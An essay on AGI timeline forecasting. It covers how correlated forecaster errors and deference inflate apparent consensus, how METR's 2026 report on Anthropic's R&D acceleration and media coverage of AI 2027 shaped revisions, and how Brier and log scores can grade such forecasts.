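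*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With unrelated errors, averaging *n* forecasts divides the variance by *n*. With correlated errors, the part that the forecasters share doesn't cancel, so the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large.

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones.

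| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters count as | 100 forecasters count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from ten forecasters to a hundred adds about a tenth of an independent opinion. One equally good forecaster whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a full independent opinion. So a reader who already follows several members of the same circle gains more from one competent forecaster outside it than from another dozen members.

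Nobody can measure the errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so the real correlation between them is unknown. Close agreement among forecasters doesn't reveal it, because they may share a mistake or all be nearly right.

### METR's report of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, tested much of this. METR, whose time horizons the *AI 2027* model used, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

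Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings at length on thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI (perhaps 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), but stressed how uncertain that share was.

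The main public evidence was an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reported that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

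METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but readers couldn't see most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and its own team disagreed on some points.

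So outsiders could argue about the report's figures, but they had to take its judgement on trust because nobody outside METR and Anthropic could form their own impression of the hidden part.

How far METR deserves that trust depends on its competence and independence. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and said publicly that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, which a reviewer under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and if he's right, they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

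METR, however, can do such work only while companies give it access. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR had acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed the offer and changed its rules so that anyone in that position must now withdraw. These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show the direction of any bias. A company preparing to sell shares might benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, but Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down.

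### The revisions that followed

Five days later the AI Futures Project published its new forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest single source. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

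The post uses several methods to estimate its date. A straight-line projection of recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives the second half of 2027. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gives late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate for November gives February 2027.

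METR's estimate, Anthropic's records and the workers' reports are all attempts to measure the same recent burst of progress, much of it inside one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than a reader could assume. If that burst proves temporary, or if easily scored tests exaggerate it, most of the methods will be wrong together. Lifland and colleagues also said they had published quickly because of the urgency, and that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

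Other prominent people followed. Christiano gave three public lectures that month, then told Patel in an interview published on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. The next day the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he had already been shortening his own timelines and that the interview had contributed to this. His *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises Christiano's argument, but also says that his words "carry considerable weight" because he is one of the most respected and qualified researchers in AI safety.

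Häggström deferred openly, as the 2022 post had asked people to do. Anyone who has heard Christiano can see that Häggström's change of mind is partly the same evidence, but a reader who sees only that another professor has shortened his timelines might count that evidence twice.

Some of these people are also close to each other. Cotra is married to Christiano, who founded and leads the Alignment Research Center. She now works at METR, which began as a project of that center. She described the report as her colleagues' work, but said publicly that it seemed to show Anthropic had passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In 2022 the survey's organisers grouped Cotra and Christiano together because they thought both views rested on similar assumptions.

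None of this shows that either adopted the other's forecast. Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and has worked on these questions for years, so he may have had his own reasons. But two people who live together and work on the same subject presumably discuss it, so their forecasts count as fewer than two independent opinions.

### Moving together for good reasons

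METR's report served partly as shared evidence. People who had expected slower progress all received the same surprising measurement in the same week, so they should have revised their forecasts at the same time and in the same direction, even without copying one another. The timing of their revisions therefore fits shared evidence and copying equally well.

A reader should update only once on a piece of evidence, however many people cite it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is about to speed up sharply, then sees a report that is three times as likely to appear if the speedup is coming as if it isn't. The reader's probability should rise to about 56%. Three commentators then announce that the same report changed their minds. If the reader treats each announcement as new evidence as strong as the report, the probability rises to 97%. If the commentators only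 read the report and believed it, the probability should have stayed at 56%.

Most commentators add something between those extremes. A good analyst may notice a flaw that the reader missed, or work out what a faster pace means for the date, as the AI Futures Project did. The analyst's reaction is then evidence about how to interpret the report. But if METR misjudged the material that Anthropic removed, no commentator could have noticed.

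Mowshowitz thought many people had been late to change their views. On thezvi, he asked why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before the report. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and worried that some people were now going too far.

His complaint is fair when applied to people who ignored the earlier figure. But a company has an interest in how fast it appears to be moving, so it was also reasonable to discount its claims until outsiders had looked at the data. METR's confirmation gave people who had discounted the claims a new reason to believe the number, even though the number itself was not new.

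Forecasters also still disagreed more than they would in a pure cascade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together on 27 November and asked about an explosion in AI progress that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge and that society needed a plan in either case. Their disagreement is more useful to a reader than agreement on one date would have been, because they had seen the same evidence and felt free to weigh it differently.

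New data from another source would be more useful still. Mother Jones described OpenAI research, released after METR's report and with richer data, that found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, though OpenAI's researchers still found AI assistance quite valuable. This doesn't refute METR, since Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, and OpenAI also chose what to publish. But the research drew on different models at a different company, so it is better evidence about whether AI progress in general has doubled its pace than another commentary on METR's figures would be.

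### Keeping one's own impression separate

The usual remedy is for people to keep two forecasts, one based on their own reasoning (their "independent impression") and one that also takes account of what everyone else thinks. The second is normally the better guide to a decision such as whether to start a doctorate. When people share their timelines, they should give the independent impression, or give both forecasts and say whom they deferred to.

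Suppose three friends would each forecast 2045 from their own reasoning. They all respect a famous forecaster who says 2029, so each averages the two dates and announces 2037. A newcomer who averages the four announced dates gets 2035, while the average of the four independent forecasts is 2041. The newcomer meant to give the famous forecaster a quarter of the weight but gave five eighths, because each friend's announced date already gave the forecaster's date half the weight.

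Some people already follow this advice. One researcher, replying to Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines, put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The researcher said they had deliberately kept these figures close to their non-deferring view to avoid setting off a cascade, and that taking other people's opinions into account would widen the range and push the median somewhat later. But they found it hard to separate their own view from other people's after discussing the question with so many of them.

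A commenter on the 2022 post raised the same difficulty, arguing that people often defer without realising it. When someone tells them that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, they believe they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the person. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments or never heard them.

The post's author replied to another reader that accepting a persuasive argument isn't deference, and that nobody has to form an independent impression in isolation. Both points can be right, but whether someone is deferring depends on whether they would have noticed if the argument had been bad, and people are poor judges of that in a field they don't know.

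Another reader proposed an experiment. Researchers would ask people how likely a claim about AI is, show them the probability given by an expert, a professor in another field or a layperson, and then ask again. They could compare how much people changed their answers with how much probability theory says they should, and learn whether people in this community defer too much and to whom.

METR's report is a harder case, because outsiders could not form an independent impression of the evidence that Anthropic removed. They can still show how their forecasts depend on METR by saying what they expect if METR is right and how much they trust METR. Lifland and colleagues did the first when they wrote "If they're right" before announcing that the world was ahead of their scenario. Anyone who repeats the announcement without those words attributes METR's judgement to the AI Futures Project.

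## How fame, endorsements and news coverage carry a forecast further

Scott Alexander had been helping with *AI 2027* for about six months when it came out, and he immediately told his readers that the forecast wasn't his. On Astral Codex Ten, he described himself as a part-time volunteer who had done some but not most of the writing and publicity. He rarely does podcasts, but he joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's in the hope that what he called "my celebrity" would get people to pay attention to Kokotajlo. He suggested that listeners think of him as a concerned Hollywood actor discussing a famine in Ethiopia with an aid expert.

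A famous blogger who helps write a forecast can interest people who would never have listened to the researchers alone, but his help doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true. An actor's concern about a famine is likewise no evidence of how bad the famine is. Alexander's own readers knew what he had contributed to *AI 2027* because he told them, but people who came across the forecast later often didn't know. In April 2026, Observer attributed it to "a team of five researchers", counting Alexander as one of them.

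### Why people listen to the famous

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White tried to explain this kind of influence in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). People learn many skills by copying others, and they do best if they copy the most skilled. But skill can be hard to see, since a good hunter may catch nothing for a week while a bad one gets lucky. A newcomer can save time by noticing whom other people watch and defer to. Each new follower makes a hunter look more worth following. The newcomer also can't tell which of the hunter's habits make him successful, so he copies many of them, including some unrelated to hunting. The same tendency may lead people to care what an actor thinks about a famine.

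Maciej Chudek and colleagues tested part of this theory on three- and four-year-olds in *Prestige-Biased Cultural Learning* (2012). The children saw bystanders watch one adult and ignore another for ten seconds. Their odds of learning from the first adult were more than twice their odds of learning from the second. When the bystanders had watched an adult use objects, the children copied how she used objects but not her food preferences.

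The theory explains why attention to a forecaster attracts more attention. But Henrich and Gil-White's hunter gets his first followers by bringing home meat, which they can see. No forecast of AGI's arrival has come true yet, so an AGI forecaster's first followers must be responding to something else, such as good writing or successful predictions about nearer events. Later followers may assume that the earlier ones had better evidence than they really had.

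In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that when a famous scientist and an unknown one work together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton thought it was unfair to the unknown scientist but could help science, because researchers have too much to read and a well-known name gets an important result noticed.

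Alexander wanted the forecast to get extra notice without getting extra credit himself, and he mostly succeeded, since journalists treat Kokotajlo as the main author. Merton's effect describes Kokotajlo's position better than Alexander's, because articles about the forecast's dates usually name Kokotajlo first or alone, even though Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the supplement on them. But Kokotajlo leads the project, so journalists also had an ordinary reason to name him.

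In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked finance experts to review the same paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. Nobody has run the same experiment with *AI 2027*, so we don't know how much Alexander's name added to its credibility.

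### What each endorsement supports

The most prominent endorsement on the front page of *AI 2027* is from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote him as saying "I highly recommend reading this scenario-type prediction" about how AI could transform the world within a few years. He added that "nobody has a crystal ball", but he thought such scenarios could draw attention to important questions and show the possible effects of new dangers.

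Bengio recommended reading the scenario, but he didn't say he expected superhuman AI in 2027 or give any other date. The front page also mentions feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this feedback informed the scenario, but they don't claim that those people agreed with the result.

The table separates what a reader can reasonably infer from each of these signals from what remains open.

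| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI | He knew how people at a leading AI company thought about AGI | Whether those people were right; he worked on governance, not on building models |
| Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard | He assigns good probabilities to questions that resolve fairly soon | Whether that skill extends to AGI |
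| Over 100 people gave feedback | The team heard many objections before publishing | Whether the reviewers agreed, or checked the timeline model |
| Bengio recommended it | A leading AI scientist thought it was worth reading | When he expected superhuman AI |
| Alexander co-wrote it | A skilled and well-known writer thought it deserved his time | Whether the date is right; he mostly defers to the others on dates |

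None of the five signals is directly about 2027, though a reader who sees them all can easily feel that there are five reasons to believe in that date. Lifland's ranking comes closest because it concerns forecasting, but his own median was 2030, so anyone who trusted his record should have expected a later date than the one in the title.

Fame, endorsements and news coverage are much better reasons to read *AI 2027* than to accept its conclusion. Most people receive far more predictions than they can check, so they have to choose which ones to read. A forecast by a competent team that a leading scientist recommends is a sensible choice.

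### Seven weeks in spring 2025

On his blog, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move as fast as in the story, and answered "Sort of no". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, this means that progress had about an 80% chance of being slower.

The New York Times profiled the team that week, in an article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The profile was more careful than much of the later coverage. The reporter said that Kokotajlo had been on OpenAI's governance team, described Alexander as a writer whom the team had "brought in", and mentioned the main authors' ties to effective altruism. Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the reporter that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". The reporter also doubted that an AI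 that was superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills it needed.

But the profile gave none of the team's medians and didn't explain that 2027 was only the most likely year. Kokotajlo had left out that qualification himself when he told the reporter, "We predict" that AI will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". His own median had by then moved to 2028. "Or so" covers some of the difference, but a reader could hardly have guessed that most of the team had later medians.

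In mid-April, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, brought the forecast to people interested in law and national security. A much larger audience heard about it on 15 May, when the New York Times published opinion columnist Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat introduced Kokotajlo as "an A.I. researcher" and greeted him as the "herald of the apocalypse". He admitted reading the report "pretty quickly" and then spending about two hours thinking dark thoughts.

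Kokotajlo soon interrupted the discussion to say that the scenario was one best guess among many possible futures, and that he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027. The headline still read "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", so people who read only the headline saw the date he had revised.

Six days later the Times published Douthat's interview with Vice President J. D. Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat brought up his previous guest's "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom", and a little later Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Vance didn't name Kokotajlo or *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant them.

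Vance didn't say he believed the forecast. He predicted that AI would mostly make workers more productive, and compared it to the cash machine, which he said hadn't reduced the number of bank tellers. He agreed that this implied a relatively slow pace of change. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots and about the end of cybersecurity. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

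Some readers of *AI 2027* saw Vice President Vance's interview as a failure for the scenario, which warns against racing China, because he was still thinking about the race. Others saw it as a remarkable success for one piece of writing, because he hadn't dismissed a pause outright. It's unclear which group is right, because nobody knows what he would have said if he hadn't read it.

Promoters soon used Vance's remark to give the forecast credibility. Rodriguez and Cox promoted a later interview with Kokotajlo by describing *AI 2027* as "a scenario read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". In a video that Coconote transcribed, the narrator says that "the world sat up and listened" to Kokotajlo, and the video illustrates this with a clip of Vance and a mention of "the world's most cited computer scientist".

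All of this accurately describes who paid attention, but Vance still expected slower change after reading the scenario, so his interest is poor evidence for the date it forecasts. A viewer who hears only that he read it will probably assume it persuaded him. Rodriguez also mentioned video adaptations with millions of views, whose audiences may never have seen the original or its footnotes.

### What other outlets kept

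In January 2026 the Guardian, calling Kokotajlo a leading AI expert, reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to automate coding later than in their scenario. Within days, news sites elsewhere in Europe had repeated the report, including Antena 3 and HotNews.ro (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*) in Romania and tportal in Croatia. Ekonomim in Turkey also ran the story, under the title *Kritik uyarı*, but credited another Turkish outlet rather than the Guardian.

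Because the four articles tell the same story, a reader can compare what each one kept.

| Outlet | How it described the 2027 date | Co-authors' later dates | Kokotajlo's remark that his dates were already later than 2027 | Vance's remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antena 3 | A "most likely" estimate | Mentioned | Quoted | He "appeared" to refer to *AI 2027* |
| tportal | The most likely estimate, not the only one | Left out | Quoted | He referred to it indirectly |
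| HotNews.ro | Only one of the probabilities | Left out | Left out | He referred to it |
| Ekonomim | When AI would be able to code autonomously | Left out | "Already long", with no year | Left out |

Each omission is small and saves a few words, but Turkish readers of Ekonomim would have thought that the team had simply predicted 2027. Antena 3 reported to its Romanian audience that the team had never agreed on that year.

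Translation probably introduced an error as well. In the ending where AI kills everyone, tportal and HotNews.ro say this happens by mid-2030, but Antena 3 says by the mid-2030s. Alexander's own summary had AI moving against humans "as early as 2030", so the plural in Antena 3's article, the more careful of the two Romanian ones, seems to have added about five years.

Other outlets made worse errors. In Ireland, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the scenario had "predicted" the destruction of humanity, without mentioning at that point that it has a second ending in which people keep control. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which a blog reposted on 19 January, opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. No version of the forecast gave that date. The writer may have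 confused the date of the story's events with its publication date, since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

Even a short news story can report a forecast's uncertainty. The Independent reported in the same month that Kokotajlo now expected AGI around 2030 but considered the date very uncertain.

Max Harms foresaw part of the problem when the scenario came out. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he gave a further reason why the median is later than the mode. Strict regulation or some other upheaval could slow AI down. Any particular upheaval is unlikely, so the most likely story has none, but there is a fair chance that at least one will happen. Harms put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. He predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast because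 most of them aren't used to reading forecasts.

### From governance researcher to leading expert

The descriptions of Kokotajlo also changed. In April 2025 the New York Times called him a former OpenAI researcher and said which team he had been on. Six weeks later Douthat called him an AI researcher. By January 2026 the Guardian was calling him a leading AI expert, while eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". In September the headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) implied that he still worked at OpenAI, which he had left two years earlier. The article's summary correctly called him a former researcher and reported his warning that AI *could* turn people into something like zoo animals.

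None of these labels is quite baseless. "AI researcher" can include people who study AI's effects, and by 2026 Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting for years and was running a research organisation. A journalist who needs two words for an authority on AGI timelines has no official register to consult. But many readers will take "leading AI expert" to mean someone who builds AI systems, and the change of label between April 2025 and January 2026 owed more to his fame than to anything new he had shown about when AGI will arrive. (Some of the 2025 results had by then turned out slower than his scenario.)

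Labels can also reduce an author's credibility. Readers who see a man called a "doomsayer" take him to be someone who always predicts disaster, before they have seen any of his reasons. Kokotajlo was given that label while he was explaining why he expected disaster later. Neither he nor his critics can do much about such labels, since editors write headlines to be short and attract clicks.

### An essay that spread without a team

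A forecast doesn't always need fame or endorsements to spread. On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He warned that AI would change society much sooner than most people realised, and compared the moment to February 2020, when few people took a virus overseas seriously. Two days later QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the essay's views at 73 million. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* later gave a reported figure of more than 80 million.

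*AI 2027* had about a million visitors in its early weeks, but that number isn't comparable to the essay's 73 million views on X. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if the person scrolls straight past. The QOSHE article also warned that X's figures aren't always reliable. The technology writer Om Malik, in om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), was sure that very few people had read all 5,000 words. He had started and stopped a dozen times himself. If 1% of 73 million viewers finished the essay, it still had a huge audience of 730,000 readers, but nobody has published the real percentage.

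Shumer's essay spread without an endorsement from Bengio or a forecasting team, but the news media still gave it some credibility. Within a day, *Fortune* had republished it as Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI*, with a photograph and his title as chief executive. He then appeared on CNBC, where he said his core message was that people should start using and experimenting with AI. Few viewers would object to that advice, and they could follow it without believing any particular date.

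Critics responded just as quickly. A writer at The Information thought the essay "lacks authorial credibility" and that Shumer had aimed it at the wrong people, since her mother wasn't on Twitter and would never see it. On 20 February, *Fortune* published a rebuttal by Chilson and Frazier, *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026). They accepted that AI can do complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible.

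Shumer's case shows that an author can reach millions of people in a week without a reputation among forecasters. His advantages included an AI company and a comparison that everyone who lived through the pandemic would understand. But *AI 2027* had an organisation behind it that kept publishing models, grades and revised dates, which gave the Guardian something new to report nine months after the forecast came out. Two cases are too few to show that endorsements make a forecast last, but a permanent team clearly gives journalists more reasons to return to it.

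### The case for passing a forecast on

Douthat gave three reasons for taking Kokotajlo seriously in his newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025), while conceding that reality would probably differ from the scenario. The first was that AI had kept surpassing many observers' expectations, so aggressive predictions had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. Checking this claim would require comparing past predictions with what happened.

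His other two reasons don't depend on the date. One is that slower progress could still leave people feeling obsolete or allow a serious accident. The other is that many of the people running AI companies share these radical expectations, so the public should know about them even if those people are deluded. Douthat used the standing of powerful people as evidence of what they might do, which is much safer than using it as evidence that they are right.

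News coverage can also present the opposing case. The day after Kokotajlo's interview, the New York Times ran an article on why AGI was unlikely to come soon. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) recommended the interview and the article together, calling them "radically contrastive". A reader who followed that advice would have been better informed than one who read only *AI 2027*.

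Even the shortened European articles included objections. Antena 3 quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and thought AI would need many more practical skills and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, said the term "AGI" had meant more when AI could only play games such as chess. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, pointed out that an army with a superintelligent computer couldn't simply insert it into strategic documents that had taken twenty years to write. Most readers of these articles would probably never have visited a forum where people discuss such objections.

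One drawback of publicity is that the people who see a correction are rarely those who saw the original claim. Journalists who reported the forecast date had no way to send the later changes to everyone who had read it. Defenders of publicity can answer that a neglected argument gets no corrections, since few people examine it. *AI 2027* is free to read, with its assumptions and code attached, so anyone who doubted a headline could check the forecast themselves.

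At least two of the paper's best-known readers seem to have judged the forecast for themselves. Douthat told Kokotajlo that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, and thought robot factories would probably take five to ten years to spread once it had a design. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but guessed that it would go substantially faster. Vance read the paper and still expected gradual change, though he had no answer in the interview on whether his government could stop AI if it had to.

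## How a timeline forecast can be scored

Douthat took Kokotajlo seriously partly because he thought aggressive predictions about AI had been better guides than cautious ones. Checking that requires scoring the predictions. Decades ago, meteorologists and statisticians worked out how to score forecasts such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but their methods need many questions whose answers are already known. When AGI will arrive is a single question whose answer nobody knows yet.

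### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is one of the most widely used scores for forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

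Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 5% to sound more certain, her expected score worsens to 0.27.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are further below it. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. A sceptic might say every January that AGI has no chance of arriving that year. If it arrives in the twentieth year, the sceptic's average Brier score is 0.05, which looks excellent, but the sceptic's logarithmic score is minus infinity, and later correct forecasts cannot raise it.

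A grader needs many forecasts to measure calibration. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including maths and video games. In each area, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But ten forecasts are too few to show much. Even with perfect calibration, AI would do three or fewer of the easier tasks 26% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent.

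A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything interesting. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Hit rates can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% success rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. The fairest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

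### What one outcome can show

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2028, and forecaster B gives it 5%.

| | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score | Change in the odds on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive | 0.09 | 0.0025 | −0.36 | −0.05 | × 0.74 |
| AGI arrives | 0.49 | 0.9025 | −1.20 | −3.00 | × 6 |

If 2028 begins without AGI, A's Brier score will be 36 times as high as B's. A journalist could truthfully report that, but A had also said that AGI probably wouldn't arrive, giving that outcome a 70% probability to B's 95%. A reader who started with even odds on which of them was the better forecaster would multiply the odds on A by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, which lowers A's chance from 50% to 42%.

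If AGI does arrive, the odds on A rise sixfold (0.30 ÷ 0.05), and a reader who started at even odds should give A an 86% chance. A reader who started at 9 to 1 against A would still favour B, by 60% to 40%. The difference between the two log scores is the logarithm of this sixfold change, so it contains the same information.

B would need about ten such successes, on unrelated questions, to reach odds of 20 to 1. One success for A would cancel almost six of them, because an event that both forecasters thought unlikely is much stronger evidence when it happens than when it doesn't.

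### Substitutes for the main event

Until AGI arrives, graders can score forecasters on nearer milestones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives each prediction a written rule for deciding whether it came true. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as a hit. It collects the "loudest" predictions, though, so the 20% success rate may reflect that selection more than the accuracy of AI forecasting in general.

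The scoring rule can also test something other than the prediction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger scores this forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and counts it as wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is strong evidence against his advice. But AI could have read scans better than radiologists while hospitals kept hiring them, so the rule doesn't test his technical claim.

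The ledger's one hit, credited to Yudkowsky, is his bet against Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The word "hit" doesn't include the probability either man gave, so nobody can compute a Brier score from it.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts that have come due, argues that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term, so forecasters need to specify what they mean. One entry is Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction that AI might solve a particular small word puzzle but would probably still fail on something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction wrong and said she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason before answering.

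Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. A survey at the end of 2024 asked people to forecast AI's results for 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

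One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated revenue, and noted that people usually expect benchmarks to beat forecasts and practical usefulness to disappoint. A grader who scored only the benchmark forecasts would have concluded that this participant overestimated AI progress, while one who scored only the revenue forecast would have concluded the opposite.

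A pace multiplier is meant to combine such measures into one number. The forecaster writes a story with dated events and later estimates how fast reality has moved compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo's February 2026 grading put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this headline figure depends on how they combined 15 quantitative predictions. They averaged the scores within each category, such as computing power, and then averaged the categories. Different versions of this method gave 58–66%. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

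The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where reality was mostly on schedule. Suppose, for example, that all seven are at 100%, and the other eight are at 50% and fall into four other categories. Averaging across predictions then gives 73%, while averaging across categories gives 60%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because their main uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, which they can track directly. Their reason is sensible, and the choice gave their own scenario the lower grade. But someone who thinks computing power drives everything else could reasonably choose 75%.

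The choice matters when they convert the pace into dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the months since April 2025 by the pace gives the dates below.

| Way of combining the predictions | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
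| Counted singly, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Counted singly, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

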